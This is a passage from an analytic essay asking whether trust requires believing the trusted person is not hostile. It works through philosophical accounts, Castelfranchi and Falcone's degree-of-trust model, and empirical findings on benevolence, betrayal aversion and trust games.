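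Nguyen reports that philosophers who work on trust find this use of the word bizarre. Hardin would probably have agreed. In a remark quoted in the InterPARES Trust database, he says he does not trust the sun to rise in any meaningful sense beyond being very confident that it will. Nguyen thinks his own account describes one kind of trust and accounts of trust in people describe another. He thinks the two can occur together, as when someone stops questioning a friend because she believes in his goodwill.

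He needs this concession to account for anxious trust. Parents who leave their baby with a new babysitter may worry all evening and still not phone home. Most people would say the parents trust her, although they have hardly stopped questioning her reliability.

### An enemy officer

None of these accounts requires the truster to believe that the other person has goodwill, but they might still require her to believe that the other person is not hostile. Baier's example of soldiers with a white flag suggests that trust does not require this belief either, and a fuller version of the example shows what each account implies.

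Suppose a captain and an enemy major agree on a two-hour truce to bring in the wounded. The captain knows that the major hates him and would happily see his company dead, but he still sends out his stretcher-bearers unarmed.

On Hawley's account, the captain trusts the major to hold fire, because the major has given his word and the captain is relying on him to keep it. The captain probably trusts the major on Holton's account too, because if the major opened fire on the stretcher-bearers, the captain might well call it treachery and would feel something he does not feel when the major shells him on an ordinary morning.

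Hardin's answer depends on the military situation. If both armies expect a long siege, the major will need more truces for his own wounded, so he has an interest in keeping this one. If he is about to withdraw for good, he no longer has that interest. The captain may still count on the major's honour, but Hardin would not call that trust.

On Nguyen's account, if the captain and his gunners spend two hours of the truce watching the enemy trench through their sights, they rely on the major without trusting him. They have begun to trust him if, by the second hour, they are smoking with their backs to the trench.

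The major can have good reasons to keep the truce. Faulkner reports Williams's list of four motives for cooperating: fear of sanctions, self-interest, valuing cooperation and valuing friendly relations. The major may fear a court martial, want his own wounded back, or think that armies ought to keep truces. Only the last of the four motives requires any friendliness. In *A Kantian Account of Moral Trust*, Israel (2024) discusses trust that another person will treat us only in morally permissible ways. This kind of trust also seems possible between enemies.

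The captain therefore believes that the major is hostile in general, but trusts him in the matter at hand. He could trust him even if he thought the hostility extended to the truce itself, as long as he believed that the major, though tempted to shoot, would not break his word. Banu makes a similar point when she writes that she might fulfil someone's trust because it is the right thing to do, although she hates them. If the captain thinks the major's hatred will make him open fire, he cannot trust him to keep the truce. But he couldn't trust a friendly ally to hold fire either, if he expected the ally's nervous recruits to start shooting. In both cases the obstacle is that he expects shooting. So far, non-hostility is not a separate condition for trust, since a truster who expects the other person to do what they are trusted to do already expects that hostility will not prevent it.

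People who say that nobody can trust an enemy may be thinking of trusting a person in general, not of trusting them to do a particular thing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley takes trusting a person in general to mean relying on them to meet whatever commitments they have. The captain could trust the major in this way if he thought the major was a man of his word. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton compare trusting a person to loving them or being their friend. If they are right, the captain can trust the major to keep the truce without trusting him in general.

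### A rival with a contract

A business rival is a less dramatic enemy, but in some ways a harder case. Suppose a baker buys her flour from a miller who also owns the other bakery in town and would be delighted if hers closed. They have a contract, but Faulkner treats backing up a handshake with an enforceable contract as a precaution, and thinks that trusting means going without precautions. To the extent that the baker counts on the courts, she may not be trusting the miller at all. Still, the contract cannot cover everything, and where it doesn't, she has to trust him or manage without trust. For example, he could send her the worst sacks when flour is short, or fail to warn her that the mill is about to stop for repairs.

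For Hardin, whether the baker should trust the miller depends on the miller's interests. Suppose he makes £400 a month from her orders and would make another £1,500 a month from her customers if she closed, ignoring any penalties in the contract. If a missed delivery in March would send her to another supplier, it would cost him £400 a month, so he has reason to deliver. If a missed delivery in Christmas week would close her bakery, it would leave him £1,100 a month better off. She can therefore trust him in March but not at Christmas, whether he hates her or is fond of her. Hardin is concerned with conflicts of interest, so on his account hostile feelings matter only if they change what the miller has reason to do.

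Now suppose the miller delivers punctually *because* he is hostile. He hopes she will come to depend on him and plans to cut her off next year, when doing so will ruin her. She has guessed this and intends to find another supplier in time. Meanwhile, she needs the flour and is sure it will come.

The miller's hostility is his reason for delivering the flour the baker is counting on, so unlike the major's hatred, it doesn't threaten the delivery. Hawley's account seems to imply that the baker trusts him to deliver, since he has a commitment to her and she relies on him to meet it. Hardin should say that she doesn't, because the miller plans to end the relationship and doesn't take her interests seriously. On Holton's account, it depends on how she would react if the flour didn't arrive. She would be angry, but it is hard to see how she could feel betrayed by a man she already knows is plotting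 against her.

Most people would probably say that the baker is using the miller's deliveries while they last, and does not trust him. If so, trust requires more than expecting someone to perform, because the truster must also not think that he is doing what she counts on in order to harm her. This non-hostility condition is much narrower than a general belief that he is not hostile, and the captain easily meets it.

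### Believing someone harmless and not suspecting them

Even this narrow condition does not require the baker to have a belief about the miller's motives, since she could meet it without ever having thought about them. In *Trust, Distrust, and In Between* (2004), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that trust and distrust both require reasons, so someone without sufficient reasons for either may neither trust nor distrust. Such a person may still have to act, and then needs a presumption, which is a rule about how to proceed until evidence overturns it. Writers on trust had often assumed that presuming distrust is easier to justify than presuming trust, but Ullmann-Margalit doubted that the case for presuming distrust was so straightforward.

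Acting on a presumption is different from having a belief. A juror who presumes that a defendant is innocent may have no opinion about whether he did it. Similarly, a tourist who asks a stranger the way to the station may believe that he means her no harm, perhaps because he has a kind face, or she may follow his directions without considering his intentions. She walks the same way in either case, but the difference matters if her companion mentions that people in this town enjoy sending tourists the wrong way. A tourist who merely did not suspect the stranger now has to form an opinion, and may stop trusting him if she can't, whereas one who already believed he was harmless has a view to defend and perhaps a reason for it.

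Someone who thinks trust requires a belief in harmlessness can say that the unsuspecting tourist tacitly believed the stranger was harmless, just as people tacitly believe the floor will hold them. This is hard to disprove. But if the only evidence for the belief is that she did not suspect the stranger, it is unclear what the belief adds to the absence of suspicion.

Infants are a better test, because they trust their mothers and presumably have no concept of ill will. Paul Faulkner argues, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an infant's trust is just confidence in its mother and need not involve any further thought. Coliva (2025) argues in *Hinge trust* that the most fundamental form of trust comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. If so, trust cannot always require a justified belief that others are harmless.

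Adults, too, mostly don't consider whether others are hostile. Nguyen quotes Kearl, a sociologist who wrote about veterans in 1989, as saying that everyday "civility assumes the nonlethal intentions of others". Commuters on a crowded platform usually haven't concluded that the people behind them won't push them onto the tracks, because the idea hasn't occurred to them. Kearl writes that such assumptions disappear in war.

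The absence of suspicion is not enough for trust, however, since the traveller neither suspects nor trusts the new family across the road.

### Which accounts rule out hostility

None of the four accounts requires the truster to believe that the other person has no ill will. They differ on what the truster can believe about that person's hostility while still trusting them.

| Account | Can one trust someone one believes to be hostile? | What the truster must believe, or not suspect |
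|---|---|---|
| Hardin | Yes, if their interest in the relationship outweighs what they would gain by doing harm | That they have their own reason to serve the truster's interests in this matter |
| Holton | Yes, if the truster would still feel betrayed by a failure | Nothing about hostility |
| Hawley | Yes, if they have a commitment and the truster relies on them to meet it | That they have a commitment |
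| Nguyen | Only if the truster has stopped questioning them in this matter | Must not be actively suspicious in this matter |

Hardin and Nguyen each imply a limited non-hostility condition. Hardin's requires a belief about the trustee's interests, while Nguyen's requires only that the truster has no active suspicions. Hawley's definition has no such condition, which is why the scheming miller is a problem for her. Holton does not state one, but it may be hard to be ready to feel betrayed by someone you believe is plotting against you.

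Some of the remaining disagreement is only about the word "trust". Hardin and Nguyen do not disagree about what happens when someone walks across firm ground without thinking about it, and Nguyen allows that trust in people can be something different. The disagreement about the captain whose gunners keep their sights on the enemy trench is also about the word. Hawley can be right that the captain trusts the major, and Nguyen can also be right that the captain lacks one kind of trust.

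The disagreement about motives is substantive because it affects what counts as betrayal. Suppose the major keeps the truce only because he fears a court martial, and the captain knows this. If the major then finds a way to avoid punishment and opens fire, Hawley can say that he betrayed the captain's trust, because he broke a commitment the captain was relying on him to keep. Baier would say that the captain was disappointed rather than betrayed, because he had relied on the major's fear.

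## How the belief that someone is harmless enters the decision to trust

Whatever we call the captain's attitude to the major, he still has to decide whether to send out his stretcher-bearers. Castelfranchi and Falcone modeled how beliefs about another person lead to a decision like this. They describe trust as the mental counterpart of delegation. The truster has a goal that someone else's action would achieve, and she leaves that action to the other person because of what she believes about them and the situation.

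### Seven beliefs

Their 2000 paper lists seven beliefs that trust depends on. The table applies them to the traveller, whose goal is to come home to living plants.

| Belief | What the traveller believes |
|---|---|
| Competence | The neighbour is able to keep the plants alive |
| Disposition | He will actually do it |
| Dependence | She needs him, or is at least better off relying on him than not |
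| Fulfilment | The plants will be alive when she gets home |
| Willingness | He has decided to water them and intends to do so |
| Persistence | He will not change his mind halfway through the fortnight |
| Self-confidence | He knows that he can do it |

The beliefs overlap, since believing that the neighbour will do the watering mostly means believing that he intends to and will stick to it. The willingness belief requires only that he intends to water the plants, whatever his motive, and none of the beliefs is about how he feels towards her.

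Some later work restores goodwill to the list. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), which builds on the theory, describes willingness as a belief that the other person will act in "your best interest". This is a much stronger condition than intending to do the task, because a paid house-sitter can fully intend to water the plants without thinking about the traveller's interests. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) stays closer to the original theory and requires only a belief that the other is willing to perform the task. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) compared the concepts used in five models of trust. They list benevolence under two models of trust in organisations but not under Castelfranchi and Falcone's, the only model of the five under which they list security.

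Definitions of trust often don't mention goodwill. Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Trust Theory* (2010) reports Castaldo's count of the words in 72 definitions, 70% of them from management and marketing. The words used at least five times include terms for risk and competence but none for benevolence or goodwill. A definition can imply goodwill without naming it, and the sample did not cover philosophy, so the count shows only that many researchers define trust without mentioning goodwill.

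### Trust in the person and trust in the circumstances

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish internal trust, in the other person's abilities and motives, from external trust, in the circumstances. The traveller may be sure of her neighbour but worry that the lock will jam.

Suppose she is choosing between the neighbour and a colleague who lives across town. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the neighbour will do his part, and a 0.8 chance that circumstances will let him succeed. For the colleague the figures are reversed, so her plants have a 0.72 chance of surviving with either man. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that she might still prefer one of them, because people differ in how far they will rely on someone they have doubts about, even when the overall risk is the same. The remedies differ too, since she can have the lock repaired if that is her worry, but to ease her doubts about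 the colleague she has to work on his motivation, his skill or his attitude towards her.

Each kind of trust can partly make up for a lack of the other. The traveller needs less trust in the neighbour if she locks her study, and she can leave it unlocked if she trusts him completely.

The belief that someone is harmless belongs with internal trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe a "nucleus of trust" made up of "unharmfulness", a sense of safety and a perception of goodwill, but their 2000 paper does not explain how the three are related. Perceived goodwill is what their *Social Trust* (2001) calls the "stronger form" of trust, and it is only one possible reason to think someone is harmless. The traveller may think her neighbour harmless because he has nothing to gain by hurting her, or because he has had keys to half the houses on the street for years and nothing has gone missing.

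In their 2010 book, Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish active from passive trust. In active trust, the truster delegates something and expects to get what she wants from it. In passive trust, she only expects to come to no harm, and so sees no need to watch the other person or protect herself. Passive trust also has a more primitive component, the feeling that there is nothing to worry about. The traveller has active trust in the neighbour who waters her plants, and may have passive trust in the passengers sitting near her on the train. Castelfranchi and Falcone also describe a stricter notion, "genuine" trust, in which the truster relies on the other to take on her goals and help her. But they say they do not want to declare any one kind of trust the only real one.

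On their account, then, trust does not always include a belief in goodwill. It is less clear whether it always includes a belief in harmlessness. When they define active trust, they name competence and willingness as the two necessary parts of the truster's good opinion of the other person, but elsewhere in the book they say that trust is also about feeling safe and not being exposed to harm. The baker, for example, believes that her scheming miller can deliver the flour and intends to, but she watches him closely. She trusts him if believing in his competence and willingness is enough, but not if active trust has to include passive trust.

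### Calculating a degree of trust

The model turns some of these beliefs into a number between 0 and 1, the degree of trust:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

willingness = intention × persistence

Each factor measures how strongly the truster believes something. "Ability" is the strength of her belief that the other person can do the task, and he may be more or less able than she thinks. "Opportunity" is the strength of her belief that circumstances allow him to do it. Because the factors are multiplied, serious doubt about any one of them lowers the product.

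The truster relies on the other person only if her degree of trust reaches her threshold. The threshold is higher when more is at risk, and it varies from person to person, since some people accept risks that others refuse. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the decision to trust rational if good evidence supports her beliefs and her degree of trust is high enough for the risk.

Suppose the traveller's threshold is 0.65. She puts opportunity at 0.9, ability at 0.9, intention at 0.8 and persistence at 0.9:

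0.9 × 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.58

This is below her threshold, so she does not give the neighbour her key. Then a friend tells her that when a pipe burst in her kitchen last winter, he spent half the night mopping the floor and never mentioned it. She concludes that he wishes her well, and raises her estimate of his intention to 0.95:

0.9 × 0.9 × (0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.69

She now gives him the key. Her belief in his goodwill changed her decision only by making her surer that he intends to do the watering. Anything else that raised her estimate of his intention to about 0.89, such as a solemn promise or a fee, would have been enough.

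Certainty about someone's goodwill cannot make up for every other doubt. If she put his ability at only 0.7, her degree of trust would be about 0.57 even with complete certainty about his intention.

### Does "trust" add anything to calculated risk?

If a decision to trust comes down to comparing 0.69 with 0.65, the word "trust" may be unnecessary. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that we don't need it in commerce. He reserved trust for special relationships between family, friends and lovers, and called "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms.

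Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, explains the argument through a loan that the sociologist James Coleman used as an example of trust. A Norwegian shipowner needed money to pay for repairs at an Amsterdam shipyard. He telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, which lent him £200,000 without a contract. Coleman thought the banker trusted the shipowner's honesty and ability to repay. But Coleman also explained the loan as a bet, which a rational person takes if the odds of winning exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Williamson replied that if the bet explains the loan, calling it "trust" adds nothing to the explanation. Hambros knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him.

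Williamson thought people act calculatively if they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take precautions worth the cost, go ahead only if they expect a net gain, and choose the partner who offers the largest gain. He thought genuine trust instead involves not monitoring the other person, being inclined to forgive them, and treating the relationship as all or nothing. A wife who worked out each month whether her marriage still offered the largest expected gain would not be trusting her husband in this sense.

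Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that Williamson would be right to discard the notion of trust if it were only a subjective probability. But they think trust also includes the beliefs that the probability comes from. In one of their examples, a young man is accompanying Mr Brown's daughter, and an anxious Mr Brown has a son at the young man's school. Mr Brown will ask his son about the young man's character, upbringing and morals, rather than for the probability of an assault. He will not care about the young man's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that begins with the probability cannot explain why he asks about some of these things and not others.

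This is a good argument for studying people's beliefs about one another, but it doesn't quite refute Williamson. He could agree that Mr Brown needs to know about the young man's character, but say that Mr Brown uses this knowledge to calculate a risk, and that there is still no need to call the result "trust".

A more serious challenge is the claim that people can make different decisions about two others who have the same overall probability of success. If they do so even when the payoffs are the same, the calculation leaves out something that matters to the truster. Betrayal aversion supports this claim, since people demand better odds from a person than from a lottery. Williamson could count the pain of betrayal as an extra loss, but then his explanation of the calculation would rely on the idea of betrayal.

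Cohen agrees with Williamson that "trust" is redundant if it only means taking a calculated risk, but he separates what trust is from the reasons for it. He thinks we trust someone when we rely on their commitment and expect the commitment itself to have some influence on what they do. This is close to Hawley's account. A firm that goes without a contract because its partner stands to make a large profit anyway is betting, whereas a firm that relies on its partner's word is trusting it, even if it has calculated that doing so will be profitable. The Hambros banker could therefore have both calculated and trusted. Cohen's view explains how trust can exist in business, but it also implies that we cannot tell from a degree of trust of 0.69 whether the traveller trusts her neighbour or is betting on him.

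### When failure is malicious

Hostility also matters to the decision because it can make failure much more harmful, an effect that the probability of success does not capture. The following example is not from Castelfranchi and Falcone, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 0.8 chance that her neighbour will look after the plants, which is worth 10 to her. If he is indifferent to her and fails, he stops coming, and she loses plants worth 5. If he is hostile and fails, he does so on purpose. He blocks the sink and leaves the tap running, and she loses 60.

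| | Indifferent neighbour | Hostile neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Expected loss | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.2 × 60 = 12 |
| Expected value | +7 | −4 |

The probability of success is 0.8 in both cases, well above her threshold of 0.65. If she looked only at that number, she would rely on either neighbour, but relying on the hostile one is a bad bet. Coleman's rule gives the same answer. The odds of success, 4 to 1, are higher than the ratio of loss to gain for the indifferent neighbour (0.5) but lower than the ratio for the hostile one (6).

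The example therefore counts against equating trust with a probability of success, but not against Williamson's account, in which calculating parties consider both the probability and the size of a loss. It also depends on the assumption that hostile failures do more damage. That is plausible, because a hostile person can choose the most damaging way to fail, but a careless neighbour can also do serious damage, such as flooding a kitchen.

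The traveller usually will not know which kind of neighbour she has. Suppose she thinks that if he failed, there would be a 50% chance it was out of malice. Relying on him is still worth +1.5, and it stays worthwhile until that chance reaches about 64%. So she can have good reason to rely on him without believing that he is not hostile. But the more harm he could do, the surer she needs to be that he is harmless. If a malicious failure would be worth −600 to her, she should rely on him only if she puts that chance below about 6%.

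Besides the threshold for the degree of trust, Castelfranchi and Falcone's model has a limit on acceptable damage, which is another way to take large losses into account. If the possible damage is above this limit, the truster refuses, however unlikely the damage is and however much she could gain. For example, if the traveller sets her limit at 50, she will refuse the hostile neighbour even if his chance of success is 0.99 and the expected value of relying on him is +9.3.

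The limit describes something people do, since many would refuse a small chance of ruin however good the average outcome looked. But it applies only to the damage, not the motive, so it treats a careless flood and a deliberate one alike. It would also be far too strict if the traveller applied it to everything that could happen, because anyone with her key could burn the house down. She has to ignore some possibilities, and believing that the neighbour is harmless may help her do that. Unless something makes her suspicious, she never considers arson, even as a tiny probability to multiply by the value of the house.

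### Weak points of the model

The formula assumes that the factors are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the traveller thinks there is an 80% chance that her neighbour is conscientious, in which case he will certainly intend to water the plants and persist. Otherwise, he will do neither. She therefore puts intention and persistence at 0.8 each, and the formula multiplies them to get 0.64. But the chance that he will both intend and persist is 0.8, because both depend on whether he is conscientious. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves point out that trust in a person and trust in the circumstances affect each other, since a capable person can create opportunities and deal with problems. They also think that being trusted can give someone a reason not to disappoint, in which case handing over the key may change the neighbour's willingness.

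The numbers are also hard to justify. Few travellers could say whether their confidence in a neighbour's persistence is 0.85 or 0.9, yet small differences across all four numbers can change the decision. If each number in the first calculation were 0.05 higher, the degree of trust would be about 0.73, well above the threshold of 0.65, but if each were 0.05 lower, it would be about 0.46, far below it. The 2010 book includes a computer implementation that uses fuzzy values, which Castelfranchi and Falcone describe as very simple and reduced. The formula is more useful for identifying which doubts matter than for deciding whether to hand over a key.

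The most important gap for the question of hostility is that the product has no separate term for malice. Hostility can enter it only as doubt about whether the other person will do the task. But a neighbour can water the plants every day and still read the traveller's letters or copy her key, and she can't tell from his watering whether he has. She could treat "nobody goes through my things" as a second goal with its own degree of trust, but only if she thought of it.

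The formula also doesn't account for ability making a hostile person more dangerous. Greater ability always raises the degree of trust in the formula, but a skilled bookkeeper who resents her employer can hide a theft better than a clumsy one. The later logical model by Castelfranchi and colleagues does not obviously address this, since it lists the trustee's opportunity, skills, abilities and willingness, but not malice.

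This gap can conceal hostility, as it does with the miller. He is good at his job and fully intends to deliver the baker's flour, because he wants her to depend on him before he cuts her off. If she puts opportunity and ability at 0.9 each, and intention and persistence at 0.95 each, her degree of trust in him is about 0.73. That may be an accurate estimate of whether the flour will arrive this week, but his plan to ruin her raises it by strengthening his intention to deliver.

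## The feeling of safety, and what studies of benevolence and trust find

The baker can work out that her flour will arrive and still feel uneasy whenever the miller is in the shop. Her degree of trust of 0.73 doesn't measure that unease. Many people would call the unease a lack of trust, and whether they are right depends partly on whether trust is a feeling.

### Whether trust is a feeling or a belief

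Jones thinks trust is at least partly a feeling. Her 1996 definition includes optimism, which she considers an emotional attitude mainly because of how trust affects attention. Shakespeare's Othello trusts Iago and misses signs of malice that anyone else would notice. Jones compares this with resentment. Someone who resents a neighbour sees her as a manipulator, and it is hard to get him to consider evidence that she isn't one. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones writes that optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another", which is how trusting people get fooled.

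Lahno also treats affective trust as an emotional attitude, by which he means a general pattern in how someone perceives the world or some part of it. On this view, the traveller's sense of safety influences which beliefs she forms about her neighbour. If she comes home to an open drawer, she assumes she left it open herself, whereas someone who felt uneasy about him would check whether anything was missing.

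Cogley replies that a belief could have the same effect. Psychologists have found that people's overall opinion of someone tends to shape their judgements of that person's particular traits, which is called the halo effect. For example, people who find a man attractive are more likely to think he is kind. Othello may simply have a high opinion of Iago and interpret everything else to match. Biased attention is therefore equally poor evidence that trust is an emotion and that it is a belief, especially since one of Cogley's examples of the halo effect begins with finding someone likeable, which is at least partly a feeling.

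Cogley has a better objection to Jones's remark that trusting is more like hoping than like predicting. He considers a wife whose husband has had an affair and still travels for work. She might not check up on him because she believes his promise to be faithful. Or she might doubt the promise but not check because constant checking would make it harder to put on a brave face for the children. In the second case, Cogley says, she entrusts the marriage to her husband and hopes for the best, but she doesn't trust him. He quotes the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who holds that the less confident we are in someone's trustworthiness, the further we are from trusting them.

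Cogley seems right that hope is not enough for trust, but optimism is stronger than hope, since an optimist expects things to go well. Jones could drop the comparison with hoping and keep most of her account.

### Believing someone is harmless but being unable to relax

The disagreement matters most when belief and feeling conflict. Suppose a woman who survived a bombing on a commuter train takes the same line to work a year later. She believes the other passengers are harmless and would bet her savings on it, but she watches every rucksack and arrives exhausted. Jones wrote in 2004 about a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she called it "basal trust" and objected that analyses of the form "A trusts B to do X" don't account for it.

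The survivor believes that the other passengers aren't hostile, but she doesn't feel safe. She trusts them if trust is only a belief, but not if it must include feeling safe. On the first view, her fear is like that of a nervous flier who knows that flying is safe. But a nervous flier may well say, "I know planes are safe, but I don't trust them," so ordinary speech doesn't settle which view is right.

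Suppose she asks the man opposite to watch her suitcase while she goes to the toilet, and he agrees. She is as tense as ever, but she believes he will do it. If she came back to find him going through her clothes, she would feel betrayed. So the kind of trust that can be betrayed doesn't seem to require a feeling of safety, although she would be much better off with one.

Feeling safe is not enough for trust either. A man may know that a charming acquaintance has cheated two of his friends and still feel completely at ease with her. If he wouldn't lend her £50, few people would say that he trusts her with money.

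A person may seem trustworthy because the surroundings feel safe. Fell and Bruza (2022), in *Proto-trust and trust attribution*, propose that people continuously and intuitively judge whether their surroundings are safe, and only afterwards attribute the resulting feeling to someone or something in particular. On this theory, a tourist enjoying a sunny café might mistake her contentment for a sense that the man at the next table is honest. Fell and Bruza asked 270 people recruited online to judge faces, first intuitively and then after prompts to give reasons. Their ratings of trust changed after the prompts. This fits the theory but doesn't establish it, since people may also change their minds when they look at a face for longer.

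Feeling safe with someone also differs from feeling cared for. A swimmer can feel safe with a bored lifeguard without feeling that he cares about her. Her feeling of safety is like a belief that he means her no harm and will do his job, while feeling cared for is like a belief that he has goodwill toward her. Philosophers usually describe affective trust as combining the two feelings.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

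Researchers who study trust at work have mostly asked people about their beliefs. Many use a model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. It lists three qualities that make people willing:

- Ability is having the skills for the matter at hand.
- Benevolence is wanting "to do good to the trustor, aside from an egocentric profit motive".
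- Integrity is sticking to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

In this model, a belief in someone's benevolence is a cause of trust, not part of it. An employee might be willing to be vulnerable to her manager because she thinks the manager cares about her, or because she thinks the manager is fair and competent.

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) combined results from 132 independent samples of adults in work-like settings, most of whom rated their leaders or coworkers. The table gives each quality's average correlation with trust, corrected for unreliable measurement, and a weight that shows how strongly the quality predicts trust when ratings of the other qualities and the rater's general tendency to trust are held constant.

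| Belief about the other person | Samples | People | Correlation with trust | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 18 | 3,885 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 20 | 3,326 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 35 | 7,284 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Benevolence therefore predicts trust even after the others are taken into account, but much less strongly than its correlation of 0.63 suggests. The difference arises because people who think their manager is kind also tend to think she is capable and fair. Benevolence had a correlation of 0.62 with ability, 0.68 with integrity and 0.20 with a general tendency to trust, which had a weight of 0.12. The whole correlation can be rebuilt from these numbers:

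0.26 + (0.62 × 0.39) + (0.68 × 0.15) + (0.20 × 0.12) ≈ 0.63

Only the 0.26 is specific to benevolence. The rest comes from its overlap with the other beliefs and with the general tendency to trust. When beliefs overlap this much, estimates of their separate weights can be unstable, so the exact ranking of the three may be unreliable.

The correlation between benevolence and trust also depended somewhat on how researchers measured trust. It was 0.79 when they asked people directly how much they trusted someone, although this figure comes from only 347 people, and 0.67 when they asked about willingness to be vulnerable. Perhaps people think of goodwill when they hear the word "trust", even if they will make themselves vulnerable for other reasons. That would help explain why the goodwill view appeals to philosophers who start from the ordinary word.

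Mayer and Davis's widely used benevolence scale combines goodwill with the absence of ill will, which seriously limits its use for studying hostility. One of its five items is that the other person "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me", and another is that the person will go out of their way to help. An indifferent manager with no reason to hurt anyone could satisfy the first item but would fail the second. Because researchers average the items into one score, a correlation between that score and trust can't show whether employees were responding to goodwill or to the absence of ill will.

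### Measuring affective trust

Daniel McAllister's 1995 study of managers distinguished cognition-based trust, which rests on beliefs about a colleague's competence and reliability, from affect-based trust, which rests on an emotional bond. But Fell and Bruza point out that research in this tradition treats affect-based trust as mutual care and concern within a relationship, which is narrower than the emotional side of trust in general. Such research would not detect the swimmer's feeling of safety with the lifeguard.

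*Revisiting the trustworthiness–trust relationship* used relative weights analysis, a method for dividing predictive power among overlapping factors, on two samples. Benevolence was more important than ability in predicting affect-based trust. For cognition-based trust, ability and integrity in behaviour were more important than sharing the other person's values. These findings fit McAllister's distinction between the two kinds of trust, but the one about benevolence is close to true by definition. People who think a colleague is benevolent will score higher on a scale that measures whether the two care about each other.

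Colquitt and colleagues left McAllister's scale and several others out of their analysis of what predicts trust, because those scales asked about the other person's qualities as well as about trust. This was sensible, since otherwise they would partly have been correlating beliefs about benevolence with those same beliefs. But it also means their analysis cannot test the claim that trust includes a belief in benevolence, because they had already defined the two as separate.

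### What correlations can show about what trust requires

Even if studies measured benevolence perfectly, its correlation with trust wouldn't show whether anyone trusts without believing the other is benevolent. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each and, in each firm, half believe that their manager is benevolent.

| | Trust her, among the 50 who believe she is benevolent | Trust her, among the 50 who don't | Correlation |
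|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 25 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Firm B | 40 | 10 | 0.60 |

The correlations are almost the same in the two firms. In Firm A, nobody trusts the manager without believing she is benevolent, which is what we would expect if trust required that belief. In Firm B, ten people do, and if they really trust her, trust doesn't require the belief. These ten people can't be identified from an average correlation, so a researcher would have to look for them and ask about their trust to tell the firms apart.

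A belief can also be necessary for trust without correlating with it. If every employee in a firm believes that the manager means no harm, that belief can't explain why some trust her and others don't, even if none of them could trust her without it. In ordinary workplaces, few people think their boss wants to hurt them, so surveys there may well underestimate how much trust depends on this belief.

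The correlations also don't establish whether trust or the belief in benevolence came first. Colquitt and colleagues warn that many of the studies measured everything at one time and took all the answers from the same person. An employee who already trusts her manager may conclude that the manager must be kind, which would be the halo effect that Cogley describes. In *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, Colquitt and Rodell (2011) studied trust in supervisors longitudinally, which can help establish the order of events. It can't rule out that something else, such as a pay rise, made employees think better of their supervisor and trust her more.

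The surveys are therefore useful mainly for the causal reading of "requires". They suggest that people are more willing to trust those they consider benevolent, and that ability and integrity also account for much of trust.

### Demanding better odds from a person

Experiments can change who or what decides the outcome while keeping the stakes the same. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) did this in *Trust, risk and betrayal* to measure betrayal aversion. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe the payoffs. The sender could keep $10 or pass it to a receiver, who then had $30 to divide. The receiver could give each of them $15, or take $22 and leave the sender $8.

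If *p* is the probability of the even split, a sender who cares only about her average winnings should be willing to pass the money when

15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) ≥ 10

This holds when *p* is at least 2/7, or about 29%. Senders named the lowest *p* they would accept, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that this minimum was higher when another person decided the outcome than when chance did.

In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States and found broadly the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* reports the gap as 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

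This kind of betrayal doesn't require hostility, since the receiver who takes $22 may only be greedy. Nothing in the experiment suggests that senders worried about ill will in particular, or that they would have required goodwill from someone they considered scrupulously fair.

### Trusting strangers against the odds

Other experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, review their work on a simplified trust game. The sender can keep $5 or give it to an anonymous stranger, for whom it becomes $20. The stranger then either returns $10 or keeps everything. The researchers asked participants how likely the stranger was to return the money, and what chance of winning they would demand before betting $5 on a lottery to win $10.

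| | One study | Another study |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate that the stranger would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance demanded from a lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Participants whose estimate met their own demand | 30% | 30% |
| Participants who gave the stranger the $5 | 64% | 56% |

At 45%, the average expected return on $5 was $4.50, but at 59% it was $5.90, a small profit. It is therefore too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that participants gave money to strangers they expected to cheat them. The comparison between the last two rows is more telling. Even if everyone whose estimate met the odds they required in a lottery gave the money, at least 34% of participants in one study and 26% in the other gave it when their estimate fell below those odds.

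Dunning and colleagues tested several explanations for the giving. Participants gave just as often when nobody could learn what they had decided, so they didn't seem to be giving to look good. Nor did they seem to be giving so that the stranger would have more money, since they were no keener on a coin flip when a win would also pay $10 to somebody else.

Dunning and colleagues favour a norm of respect as the explanation. Keeping the $5 implies that the stranger is dishonest, and people feel they ought not to insult someone like that. To test this, the researchers had some of the strangers flip a coin instead of choosing, so that keeping the money implied nothing about the stranger's character. The share of participants who gave the money fell from 67% to 44%, although the coin gave them slightly better odds. Participants also rated keeping the money as less rude when the stranger flipped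 a coin.

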